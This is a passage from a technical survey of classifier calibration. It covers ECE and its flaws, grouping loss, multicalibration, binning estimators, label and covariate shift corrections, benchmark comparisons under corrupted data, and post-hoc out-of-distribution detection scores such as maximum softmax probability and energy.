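The last two classifiers both have an ECE of zero and differ only in resolution. Temperature scaling could turn the first classifier into the second but never into the third. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, prove more generally that a correction using only the classifier's output can improve reliability but cannot recover information about the picture that the output has lost.

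Meteorologists have used this split since the 1970s. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, extended it to any number of classes and to every strictly proper score. A score is strictly proper if its expected value is best only when the forecaster states the true probabilities. Log loss and the Brier score are strictly proper, but ECE is not, because a forecaster can get a perfect ECE of zero by always stating the overall frequency as well as by stating the true probability for each picture.

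ECE can also make a good method look bad. In *JUCAL* (2026), calibrate-then-pool came second overall on the other measures but was among the worst on ECE. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado help explain this result by showing that averaging several calibrated classifiers generally gives one that is not calibrated.

### Errors that cancel between groups

Suppose a bird classifier gives every answer with confidence 0.8. Half of the pictures are close-ups and half are distant shots, and it is right on 95% of the close-ups and 65% of the distant shots. Overall accuracy is 80%, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. But someone who only photographs birds from far away would expect 20 mistakes in a hundred pictures and get 35.

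Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, study this kind of error under the name grouping loss. Let $s$ now be the confidence, $c$ the accuracy among all pictures with that confidence, and $q$ the true probability that the answer for a particular picture is right. The Brier score for "right or wrong" is then

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(s-c)^2\bigr] + \mathbb{E}\bigl[(c-q)^2\bigr] + \mathbb{E}\bigl[q(1-q)\bigr]$$

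The middle term is the grouping loss. If difficulty doesn't vary within the close-ups or within the distant shots, the three terms are 0, 0.0225 and 0.1375. Calibrating the classifier removes the first term but doesn't change the second.

In their medical example, a calibrated model assigns a group of people a 60% risk of cancer, and 60% of them have it. But everyone in one half of the group could have cancer, and only 20% of the other half. High accuracy does not rule out such errors either, because the predicted class depends only on which side of 0.5 the probability falls. They construct a classifier that is calibrated and as accurate as possible, yet assigns the wrong probability to every input.

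Measuring the grouping loss is difficult because nobody observes $q$. Each picture typically appears once, with one label, and Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025) point out in *Calibrated and uncertain?* that no experiment can confirm that a classifier states the true probability for every input. Perez-Lebel and colleagues compute a lower bound on the loss. They take inputs with similar confidence, divide them into regions by their features, and compare accuracy between the regions. This method misses differences within each region, but they still found grouping loss in pretrained image and language networks, especially when the data had changed.

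### Multicalibration

A natural response is to require calibration within groups as well as overall. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) proposed this in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* and called it multicalibration. They were concerned with fairness. A lender could assign every member of a disadvantaged community the community's average probability of repaying a loan. Those predictions would be perfectly calibrated for the community but unfair to members who are more likely to repay.

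A predictor is multicalibrated for a collection of groups, which may overlap, if it is calibrated on every group to within a tolerance $\alpha$. The algorithm looks for a group and a predicted value at which the prediction and the observed frequency differ by more than the tolerance, shifts those predictions to remove the difference, and repeats until it finds no more. If the collection includes close-ups and distant shots, the confidence of 0.8 becomes 0.95 for close-ups and 0.65 for distant shots. Correcting one group can disturb another that overlaps with it, but the search still ends because each correction brings the predictions closer to the true probabilities.

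Making a predictor multicalibrated hardly reduces its accuracy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that one can turn any predictor into a multicalibrated one whose expected squared distance from the true probabilities exceeds the original's by less than $6\alpha$. When the procedure changes the predictions a lot, it makes them more accurate.

The groups used to check calibration have to be definable in advance, from the input alone. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who predicts a 0.8 chance of rain on each of ten days in one city, and it rains on eight of them. The forecast was badly wrong for the group made up of the two dry days, but nobody could have picked those days out beforehand. Similarly, any imperfect classifier fails on the group of pictures it misclassifies. If every possible group counted, including single pictures, the predictor would have to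 give the exact probability for each picture, which it could not learn from a small sample. They therefore allow only groups that a simple rule can identify, such as a combination of four attributes or a small decision tree.

The number of examples the multicalibration algorithm needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so adding many groups takes little extra data. It grows much faster as the groups get rarer or the error tolerance gets tighter. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) establishes that reducing the error tenfold takes about a thousand times as many examples if the collection of groups may grow as the tolerance shrinks, and about a hundred times as many if the collection is small and fixed. The factor is also about a hundred for ordinary calibration, which requires only an estimate of the overall frequency. A constant predictor that gives this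 frequency for every case is calibrated.

Multicalibration still guarantees only an average over each listed group. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to predicting when a language model's answer is a hallucination, where the groups could be topics such as medicine. The predictions could then be right on average for medical questions but too low for questions about doses and too high for questions about anatomy. Multicalibration gives no guarantee for unlisted groups, so it would detect a classifier's reliance on backgrounds only if the listed groups separated those backgrounds. The practical gain can also be small. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Hansen and colleagues in which multicalibrating an already trained model had limited effect on tabular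 data.

### Estimating the error from a finite test set

So far the ECE has been exact, but in practice it is estimated from bins, and errors can cancel within a bin just as they do between groups. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) gives an extreme case. A classifier makes 450 predictions with confidence 0.52, all wrong, and 550 with confidence 0.58, all right. With ten bins of equal width, all 1,000 predictions fall into the same bin, where average confidence is 0.553 and accuracy is 0.55, so the ECE is 0.003. With the two sets in separate bins, it is 0.465.

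In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019), Kumar, Liang and Ma proved that, with unlimited data, binning can lower the measured calibration error but never raise it. They tested the size of this effect on a VGG16, an older convolutional network with 64.3% accuracy on ImageNet. They recalibrated it with Platt scaling on 20,000 pictures, used 5,000 to choose bins with equal numbers of predictions, and measured the error on another 25,000 as the root of the average squared gap. With 15 bins, the number Guo and colleagues had used, the error was about 0.02. Finer bins gave higher values, and Kumar and colleagues concluded that the true error was at least twice as large. They found the same pattern with ECE.

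Coarse bins hide real calibration error, but finer bins inflate the ECE because each contains fewer predictions. If a perfectly calibrated classifier makes 1,000 predictions, spread evenly over 100 bins, each bin contains only ten. In a bin with confidence 0.8, the accuracy will differ from 0.8 by about 0.10 on average, purely by chance. The formula takes absolute values, so these chance gaps add up instead of cancelling, and the classifier appears miscalibrated. An ECE is therefore hard to interpret without the number of bins and the size of the test set.

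Kumar and colleagues took a good correction for the squared calibration error from meteorology. It subtracts from each bin's squared gap an estimate of the part due to chance, $a(1-a)/(m-1)$, where $a$ is the bin's observed accuracy and $m$ is its number of predictions. In the example, the chance part and the amount subtracted both average 0.016. They proved that, with this correction, the number of test pictures needed grows with the square root of the number of bins rather than in proportion to the number of bins. The correction deals only with chance, so errors can still cancel out within a bin.

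Scaling-binning removes the variation hidden within bins by changing the classifier's output. It first fits a smooth correction such as Platt scaling, then sorts the corrected probabilities into bins and replaces each with its bin's average, so the classifier can output only a limited set of values. Histogram binning also leaves no hidden variation, but it averages right-or-wrong outcomes, which are much noisier than the fitted values. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures for fitting and 100 bins per class, scaling-binning had a 35% lower calibration error than histogram binning. Rounding the probabilities loses a little resolution, though not much if there are many bins.

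Others have tried to choose the bins better. Nixon and colleagues put the same number of predictions in every bin and checked whether rankings of recalibration methods stayed the same as the number of bins changed. The average rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, was 0.59 with these bins and 0.37 with bins of equal width. The rankings were more stable but still changed, and *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) reports that other researchers also found such measures sensitive to the choice of bins. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) proposes CORP, a method that uses isotonic regression to choose the bins from the data, so nobody has to set the number of bins. CORP also splits the Brier score exactly into miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty, none of which can be negative.

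Calculating the separate parts requires some grouping of this kind. According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), the three-term split is uninformative when every prediction has a different probability. Each picture is then its own group, so resolution cancels uncertainty and reliability equals the whole score. The total Brier score and log loss need no bins, which is a good practical reason to follow Chidambaram and Ge's advice and always report one of them beside the ECE.

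### Calibration for every class

The probabilities that ECE ignores can matter a great deal. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, a diagnosis system gives a patient a 50% chance of a benign tumour and a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer, and the doctor may care most about the 10%.

The usual calibration score checks only the probability given to the predicted class. Full calibration checks the probabilities for all classes, but it requires comparing pictures that have the same complete list of probabilities, and with 1,000 classes hardly any two pictures do. Classwise calibration is a compromise that checks each class separately. For example, of all the pictures given a 10% chance of belonging to a class, 10% should belong to it. Even this needs enough examples of every class. Chidambaram and Ge proved, for a family of measures that includes squared error, that the calibration error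 for the predicted class is never larger than the error for the full list, so the usual score is a lower limit on the full error.

Pooling the classes also allows errors to cancel, since a network may be overconfident when it answers "duck" and underconfident when it answers "gull". Nixon and colleagues therefore computed ECE separately for each class and averaged the results. On ImageNet, histogram binning reduced the ordinary ECE from 0.067 to 0.015 (78%), but the class-by-class ECE only from 0.224 to 0.181 (19%). Most of the apparent improvement therefore disappears when the classes are measured separately, although some of the remaining 0.181 must be chance, given how few test pictures each of the 1,000 classes has.

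The choice of measure can also change which method ranks first. Nixon and colleagues ranked eight recalibration methods on CIFAR-10 by 32 measures. Temperature scaling came first by ordinary ECE and third by the class-by-class version, behind two forms of histogram binning.

### When people disagree about the label

All of these measures treat the label as correct. If 60 of 100 people call a blurred bird a waterbird and 40 call it a landbird, a dataset usually records "waterbird". A classifier that answers "waterbird" with confidence 0.98 on many such pictures looks almost perfectly calibrated, because its answer matches the recorded label every time.

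Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, used two datasets, CIFAR-10H and ChaosNLI, to measure how far temperature scaling falls short when the target is the full spread of human answers. CIFAR-10H has an average of 51 human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures. ChaosNLI has 100 human judgements for each sentence pair on whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Its pairs come from two older datasets, SNLI and MNLI, and many are ambiguous.

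Dogah tested three ResNets on the pictures and three sizes of BERT, a family of language networks, on each set of sentence pairs, nine combinations in all. For each combination, Dogah fitted one temperature by minimising log loss on ordinary single labels in a validation set, and a second by minimising the Brier score against the human distributions on half of the test examples. Dogah then compared the two temperatures on the other half, and ran everything three times with different random seeds.

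| | Excess Brier score with the ordinary temperature | Ratio of second temperature to ordinary one |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, three ResNets | 0.002 to 0.003 | 1.26 to 1.32 |
| ChaosNLI, pairs from SNLI | 0.045 to 0.053 | about 2.2 to 3.5 for all sentence pairs |
| ChaosNLI, pairs from MNLI | 0.074 to 0.134 | |

The second temperature was higher in all nine cases, so the ordinary one left the networks too confident relative to human opinion. Isotonic regression gave similar results. The difference was tiny on pictures, where the ResNet-50's Brier score was 0.139 with one temperature and 0.136 with the other. It grew with network size on the SNLI pairs but shrank on the MNLI pairs. Dogah treats the MNLI result as inconclusive because those networks were right only 50% to 53% of the time.

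The large figures for language probably overstate the effect of disagreement. The second temperature had an advantage because it was fitted to the same measure and the same kind of examples as the final test. For the smallest network on the MNLI pairs, the ordinary temperature left an ECE of 0.241 even against majority labels, and the second reduced it to 0.041. The ordinary temperature did that badly on single labels because it was fitted to examples unlike those in the test, so part of the gap is unrelated to how many people labelled each pair. The CIFAR-10H comparison has less of this problem, and the gap there is small.

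The harm comes from taking the majority vote, not from using single labels. If each label came from one randomly chosen person, 40% of the blurred birds would be labelled "landbird", and minimising log loss would push the model's confidence in the majority label towards 0.6. Taking the majority vote removes that information. Whether 0.6 is the right target depends on the task. The blurred bird belongs to one species even if every observer misidentifies it, but for an ambiguous sentence there may be no better standard than what readers take it to mean.

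## Calibration when the data change

A calibrated classifier may stop being calibrated when the data change. The surest remedy is to label pictures from the new setting and refit the correction. Labelling takes time and money, while unlabelled pictures from the new setting are usually easy to get. How much unlabelled pictures alone can help depends on what has changed.

### Label shift

Suppose a classifier learned from equal numbers of waterbird and landbird pictures taken at a reserve in summer, and its probabilities are correct for that season. In autumn most of the waterbirds migrate, and only 10% of new pictures show one, although birds of each kind look the same as before. If the classifier gives a new picture a probability of 0.8 for waterbird, that is now far too high, though it would have been right in summer.

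Bayes' rule gives the correction. The probability of a class given a picture is proportional to $p(x \mid y)$, how often that class produces such a picture, times $p(y)$, how common the class is. Only $p(y)$ has changed. The engineer therefore multiplies each class's probability $p_k$ by its new frequency $\pi'_k$ over its old frequency $\pi_k$, and rescales the results to sum to one:

$$p'_k = \frac{(\pi'_k/\pi_k)\,p_k}{\sum_{j}(\pi'_j/\pi_j)\,p_j}$$

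For this picture, waterbird gets 0.8 × 0.1/0.5 = 0.16 and landbird gets 0.2 × 0.9/0.5 = 0.36. Dividing each by their sum, 0.52, gives probabilities of 0.31 and 0.69, so the prediction changes from waterbird to landbird. Temperature scaling could not have made this correction because it never changes the predicted class.

The correction is valid only if $p(x \mid y)$ stays the same. If the ducks left and the herons stayed, a typical waterbird picture would look different, and the formula would give wrong probabilities. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019) gives medical diagnosis as a case where the assumption is plausible. During an outbreak many more people have the disease, but it causes the same symptoms as before.

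The new class frequencies are often unknown, but they can be estimated from unlabelled pictures. In 2002, Saerens and colleagues proposed a simple procedure that starts from the old frequencies, corrects the probabilities for every new picture, averages them to get the next estimate of the frequencies, and repeats until the estimate settles.

Suppose the bird classifier gives every picture a probability of either 0.8 or 0.2 of showing a waterbird. In autumn, when 10% of the pictures show waterbirds, 80% of the waterbirds and 20% of the landbirds get 0.8, which makes 26% of all pictures. The procedure's first three estimates of the share of waterbirds are 0.36, 0.27 and 0.22, and later ones approach the correct 0.10. Counting the pictures labelled as waterbirds would give 0.26. Alexandari and colleagues proved that the quantity the procedure maximises is concave, so it has no local maximum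 below the global one.

The procedure needs calibrated probabilities for every class, and a single temperature may not provide them. Alexandari and colleagues found that after temperature scaling on CIFAR-10, the average probability for a class still differed from the class's actual share of the pictures. Adding an offset for each class greatly reduced this bias. Such offsets had brought little benefit in the 2017 comparison of recalibration methods, which measured only confidence in the predicted class.

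Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, confirmed that offsets matter here. They tested the procedure on CIFAR-10 under extreme label shift, with 2,500 held-out pictures. The mean squared error in the estimated ratios of new to old class frequencies was 0.0141 without calibration, 0.0095 after temperature scaling and 0.0009 after vector scaling, which includes the offsets.

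Better probabilities can make some measures of performance worse. In the autumn example, the uncorrected classifier is right on 80% of pictures and finds 80% of the waterbirds. After the correction, no picture has a waterbird probability above 0.31, so the classifier labels every picture a landbird. This makes it right on 90% of pictures, but it finds no waterbirds. Zhang and colleagues saw a milder version of this under extreme shift, where accuracy rose slightly but average recall (the share of each class that the classifier finds, averaged over classes) fell markedly. Always choosing the most likely class causes this problem. Someone looking for waterbirds could instead check every picture with a corrected waterbird probability above 0.2.

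### Covariate shift

Covariate shift leaves $p(y \mid x)$, the chance of each label given a picture, unchanged. A classifier whose output equals that chance for every picture stays calibrated however the mix of pictures changes. Each picture with an output of 0.8 has an 80% chance of showing a waterbird, so any collection of such pictures will contain about 80% waterbirds.

A classifier that is calibrated only on average has no such guarantee. The earlier classifier gave every picture a confidence of 0.8 and was right on 95% of close-ups and 65% of distant shots, so it was calibrated only because the two were equally common. At a site where 90% of pictures are distant shots, its accuracy falls to 68% while its confidence stays at 0.8. The expected calibration error (ECE) rises from zero to 0.12, although its accuracy on each type of picture is unchanged.

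Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, derived the exact condition under which calibration survives. With $q(x)$ again the true probability that the answer for picture $x$ is right, accuracy at a given confidence level $p$ stays the same if and only if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\bigl[q(x) \mid \hat{p} = p\bigr] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\bigl[q(x) \mid \hat{p} = p\bigr]$$

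A classifier can therefore stay calibrated even if the pictures at each confidence level change completely, as long as the new ones are as difficult on average as the old ones. The classifier in the example does not stay calibrated because it gives both easy and hard pictures a confidence of 0.8, and the new site has more of the hard ones. If it gave close-ups 0.95 and distant shots 0.65, it would stay calibrated for any mix of the two, provided that neither group became harder.

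Importance weighting is the standard correction when labels exist only for the old data. It gives each old picture a weight equal to how common such pictures are in the new setting divided by how common they were before:

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

The engineer then fits the temperature on the old labelled pictures as usual, but multiplies each picture's log loss by its weight. In the example, close-ups fall from 50% to 10% of pictures, so they get a weight of 0.2, and distant shots rise from 50% to 90%, so they get 1.8. The weighted accuracy on the old pictures is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 1.8 × 0.65 = 0.68, which equals the accuracy at the new site. The fitted temperature lowers the confidence from 0.8 to 0.68 without any new labels.

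Nobody knows the weights for real pictures, so engineers estimate them. They often train a second classifier to tell old pictures from new ones, using equal numbers of each. If this classifier gives a picture a 0.9 probability of being new, the estimated weight is 0.9/0.1 = 9.

The method works only if the old data include enough pictures like the new ones. If just 10 of 1,000 old pictures are distant shots, and the new site still has 90%, each of the 10 gets a weight of 90, and together they carry nine tenths of the total weight. An accuracy measured on 10 pictures has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, so the resulting temperature would depend largely on luck. If the new site also has pictures taken at night and the old data have none, weighting can't help, because there are no night pictures to weight. Changes of camera or style often create this problem. Dong and colleagues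 looked for another method because, they say, large or unbounded weights are unstable.

### When the link between features and label changes

Each formula above requires some part of the old relation between pictures and labels to stay fixed. If that relation can change freely, unlabelled pictures are not enough to determine a correction. When ornithologists move a species from one list to the other, as in the earlier example, the pictures and the classifier's outputs stay the same, but its confidence on that species is now badly wrong. A procedure that uses only pictures would give the same correction whether or not the lists had changed, so it must be wrong in one of the two cases.

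We may not be able to tell from unlabelled pictures which kind of shift has occurred. In autumn, the classifier gave 26% of pictures a waterbird probability of 0.8 and the rest 0.2. Under label shift, the correct probability for the first group is 0.31, and 10% of all pictures show waterbirds. The same outputs could also come from covariate shift, in which the reserve has fewer pictures for which 0.8 is correct. The original probabilities would then still be right, and about 36% of pictures would show waterbirds.

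A few labels would be enough to tell the two shifts apart. Among 50 pictures from the first group, we would expect about 15 waterbirds under label shift and 40 under covariate shift. Without labels, we have to choose between them using knowledge of how the data arise, such as the fact that diseases cause symptoms. Alexandari and colleagues call the problem intractable without some assumption about the shift.

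### The 2019 comparison

Engineers often calibrate a classifier once and then use it on data that change in unknown ways. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran the first large comparison of how methods for estimating uncertainty perform on such data. They trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one on ImageNet, then applied 16 kinds of corruption, including blur and noise, to the test images at five levels of severity. They also tested classifiers on handwritten digits, newsgroup posts, advertising data and bacterial DNA.

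They compared an uncorrected network and temperature scaling, with the temperature fitted on undamaged data, to several methods that average over many possible networks. These methods are meant to capture epistemic uncertainty, or uncertainty about which model is correct. A deep ensemble averages the probabilities from several networks, each trained separately from a different random start, and they used ten. In an ensemble of three, if the networks put the probability that a damaged picture shows a waterbird at 0.95, 0.90 and 0.25, the ensemble's probability is 0.70. The networks tend to agree on pictures like those in training and can disagree more on unfamiliar ones, so the ensemble's average confidence can fall when the data change.

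Dropout gets a similar effect from one network by switching off random units and averaging over many runs. Stochastic variational inference learns a range of plausible values for each weight and averages over samples from those ranges. To reduce computation, some versions of both methods apply the randomness only to the last layer.

The table shows the lower quartile, median and upper quartile of ECE across the corrupted test sets, in that order.

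| | CIFAR-10: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | ImageNet: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

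Temperature scaling improved on the uncorrected network at every point in the table. On CIFAR-10 it beat the ensemble at the lower quartile, but its ECE rose much faster as conditions got worse. At the upper quartile, the ensemble's ECE was about 40% lower on CIFAR-10 and 60% lower on ImageNet. The ensembles were also the most accurate under shift. Single networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under medium or heavy corruption, so extra parameters alone do not explain the ensembles' advantage. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit, but all five must be trained and run.

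The ranking did not hold on every dataset. On handwritten digits that Ovadia and colleagues had rotated or moved, variational inference did best by a wide margin despite having the lowest accuracy on ordinary digits, but it was hard to train on larger problems. For the advertising task, which was to predict clicks, the researchers simulated a shift by replacing some categories in the data with random ones. Temperature scaling made calibration worse on this task, with a median ECE of 0.113 against 0.097 without it. The ensemble did not improve ECE either, with a median of 0.100, although it had a better Brier score.

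None of these methods makes confidence trustworthy on new classes. The DNA classifiers were trained on ten classes of bacteria, and the test mixed sequences from those classes with sequences from 60 others. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the predictions with confidence of at least 0.9 were correct.

A simple model shows why a temperature fitted on old data can fail. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (Bahi, 2026) studies networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations. For a simplified two-class version, Bahi proved that a classifier calibrated on the old graph has confidence $\sigma(t)$ but accuracy $\sigma(\kappa t)$ on a new one. Here $t$ is the size of the difference between the two logits, $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the two-class softmax, and $\kappa$ depends on the shift.

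If $\kappa$ is 0.5, an answer with a difference of 2 has a confidence of 0.88 but an accuracy of 0.73. A temperature of $1/\kappa = 2$ would correct this exactly, but choosing it requires knowing $\kappa$, or equivalently the accuracy on the new graph. On five real graphs, Bahi found that a single temperature chosen with that knowledge restored calibration, while estimates made without labels were unreliable.

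### Satellite images under cloud

The 2019 results came from networks that are now old. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer pretrained models avoid the problem. They compared 16 feature extractors, or encoders. Eight were trained on satellite or aerial images, seven were trained on ordinary photographs, and one used random filters as a baseline. They kept each encoder fixed and trained only a linear classification layer on top, a common way to use such models. The tasks came from four collections of satellite and aerial images.

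On clean images, average ECE was 0.034 for the satellite-trained encoders and 0.038 for the general ones. The researchers added simulated cloud and shadow at five levels, from about 20% to complete cover. At the third level, average accuracy over all 16 encoders fell from 84% to 34%, and almost every encoder became overconfident. Temperature scaling, fitted on 400 clean images, raised the average ECE of the satellite-trained encoders from 0.400 to 0.403 and that of the general ones from 0.241 to 0.251.

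Those averages include changes in both directions. Temperature scaling lowered one encoder's ECE by 0.066 and raised another's by 0.069. One would expect this from a correction fitted to clean images. If a classifier is slightly underconfident on those images, the fitted temperature raises its confidence, which increases its calibration error under cloud.

At the same cloud level, ensembles of five classification layers reduced ECE for 11 of the 15 encoders tested. The average reduction for the satellite-trained group was about 0.04, which left most of the error in place. The result is weaker than in 2019, probably because all five members shared one encoder and could differ only in how they used its features. Ovadia and colleagues found something similar on CIFAR-10, where the methods that randomised only the last layer had a slightly higher median ECE than the uncorrected network.

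A Gaussian-process head helped more. It replaces the linear layer with a model that averages the predictions of many possible functions from features to classes. It roughly halved ECE under severe cloud at similar accuracy, but on clean images its ECE was 0.108, three times that of the linear layer. Whether it is the better choice depends on how often the classifier will be used on cloudy images.

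ECE on clean images was also a poor guide to which encoder to choose. Its rank correlation with ECE at the third cloud level was only 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. That figure is imprecise because there were only 16 encoders, but the correlation also fell as sensor noise and motion blur became more severe. In the 2021 comparison of 180 image models, by contrast, the best models on ordinary pictures mostly stayed the best on changed ones.

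Lehmann and colleagues point out that their corruptions only approximate real conditions and that retraining the encoders, which they did not do, might change the results. At complete cloud cover, average accuracy was 15%, so even perfect calibration would only have shown that most answers were wrong.

### Training with unlabelled data from the new setting

None of the corrections in the satellite study used cloudy images, but the method of Dong and colleagues uses data from the new setting. It needs unlabelled inputs from that setting and labelled examples from the old one while the classifier is being trained, and it assumes pure covariate shift.

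The method turns the condition for calibration into a training penalty. An extra output layer learns from the old labels to estimate $q(x)$, the probability that the classifier's answer is right. The method groups old and new inputs by confidence and, within each group, compares the average estimate for the old inputs with the average for the new ones. The penalty grows with the difference between these averages, and training minimises it together with the usual log loss. This pushes the classifier towards giving the same confidence to equally difficult inputs, whether they are old or new.

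The table gives three of the results as ECE. The last column shows what calibration with labels from the new setting achieved.

| Old data → new data | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Importance weighting | New method | With new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits → photographed house numbers (LeNet-5) | 0.619 | 0.613 | 0.637 | 0.215 | 0.010 |
| Paintings, cartoons and sketches → photographs (ResNet-50) | 0.223 | 0.209 | 0.222 | 0.069 | 0.038 |
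| ImageNet photographs → sketches (Vision Transformer) | 0.558 | 0.537 | 0.327 | 0.129 | 0.015 |

Temperature scaling barely helped in any of the three cases, just as in the satellite study. The new method reduced ECE by about two thirds or more. In the image tests of confidence in the predicted class, it changed accuracy by at most about two percentage points. Its lead over the best alternative was often small. On the sketches, an earlier method that blends unlabelled pictures from the new setting to imitate labelled data reached an ECE of 0.157. The benefit may therefore come more from having unlabelled data from the new setting than from this particular penalty.

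An ECE of 0.215 is still too high to trust the classifier's stated confidence. The extra layer is a likely weak point because it learns to estimate $q(x)$ from old labels alone. Its estimates for house numbers are based on handwritten digits, so a lack of overlap between old and new inputs can still cause errors. The method also requires retraining the classifier, knowing the new setting in advance, and collecting inputs from it. For a satellite classifier, that would mean gathering images with the expected kinds of cloud before training, though they wouldn't need labels.

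## How a trained classifier is used to flag unfamiliar inputs

Calibration corrects the system's confidence in its answer, whereas an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector lets the system withhold the answer. Most detectors are post-hoc, meaning that engineers build them from an existing classifier without retraining it. This is convenient because retraining a large pretrained network is expensive, and its original training data may not be public.

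### A score and a threshold

The detector gives each picture $x$ a score $S(x)$, which is higher for more familiar pictures. The system accepts the picture if $S(x)$ is at least a threshold $\lambda$. The threshold is usually set so that 95% of held-out in-distribution (ID) pictures pass, which can be done without any OOD pictures.

Suppose a bird classifier's detector scores 20 new pictures of birds and five of boats. Ten of the birds score 0.9, nine score 0.7 and one scores 0.4. The boats score 0.95, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3. With a threshold of 0.7, the detector accepts 19 of the 20 birds (95%), but also two of the five boats. The share of OOD pictures accepted at this threshold, here 40%, is called the FPR95, short for "false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%", where a positive is a picture accepted as ID. A lower FPR95 is better.

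AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen ID picture scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD picture. The 20 birds and 5 boats in the example form 100 pairs. No bird scores above the first boat, ten score above the second, 19 above each of the third and fourth, and all 20 above the last. A bird therefore scores higher in 68 of the 100 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.68. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

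Neither number depends on how common OOD pictures are, although this largely determines what share of the rejected pictures are OOD. If 100 of 10,000 pictures are OOD and the FPR95 is 40%, the detector rejects 60 of those 100. It also rejects 495 (5%) of the other 9,900, so only 11% of the rejected pictures are OOD.

### Confidence as a score

The simplest detector uses the confidence itself, under the name maximum softmax probability (MSP):

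$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k p_k(x)$$

In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed a baseline method that flags an input as unfamiliar when the classifier's highest softmax probability falls below a threshold. The intuition is that a classifier tends to be less confident about inputs unlike those it was trained on. The method needs no data beyond the held-out images used to set the threshold.

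They used the same score for two tasks. The first was failure detection, which means finding ID inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The AUROC for this task was 0.97 on handwritten digits, 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and 0.87 on CIFAR-100. The second was OOD detection, which they tested on images, text and speech. Some of the OOD results are below.

| Classifier trained on | OOD inputs | AUROC | Average confidence on OOD inputs |
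|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of scenes | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs of scenes | 0.91 | 0.56 |
| Handwritten digits | Printed characters | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Handwritten digits | Random Gaussian noise | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Film reviews (positive or negative) | Product reviews | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| 15 newsgroup topics | Five other topics | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Parts of speech in newspaper text | Blogs | 0.61 | 0.93 |
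| English speech | Chinese speech | 0.85 | 0.64 |

Hendrycks and Gimpel warn that the softmax value viewed alone is a misleading measure of confidence because of the results in the last column. The digit classifier had an average confidence of 91% on pictures of pure noise. MSP could still separate noise from digits fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.90, because confidence on real digits was usually even higher. They attribute the high confidence on noise to the exponential in the softmax, which turns small differences between logits into large differences in probability. With two classes, increasing the gap between the logits from 2 to 4 raises the confidence from 0.88 to 0.98.

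Confidence is less useful for flagging unusual inputs that are no harder to classify. In another speech test, background noise raised a classifier's error rate only from 29.7% to 30.4%, and the average AUROC of MSP was 0.80. Hendrycks and Gimpel added a small network that learned to tell clean recordings from artificially noisy ones, and it reached 0.97 on kinds of noise that weren't used to train it. Users might not want to reject those recordings, though, since the classifier handled them almost as well as clean ones.

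The entropy of the output, $-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, is high when the probability is spread over many classes. Its negative serves as a score similar to MSP. With two classes, this score ranks pictures exactly as MSP does, but with more classes it also depends on how the probability outside the top class is divided.

In *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026) tested whether a different training objective would improve such scores. They trained 18-layer ResNets with either the usual log loss or one of three alternatives, including one that teaches the network to represent images of the same class similarly. The log loss gave the most consistent AUROC overall. Each objective was paired with its own choice of score, so the study compares combinations of objective and score, but the results give no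 strong reason to abandon ordinary training.

### The level of the logits

The softmax depends only on differences between logits, so MSP does not reflect how high the logits are overall. Logits of (4, 1, 0) and (10, 7, 6) both give a confidence of 0.94. If familiar pictures tend to produce higher logits, MSP discards useful information.

The simplest remedy is to use the largest logit itself, $S(x) = \max_k z_k$, which is 4 for the first picture and 10 for the second. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a smooth version that uses all the logits:

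$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}$$

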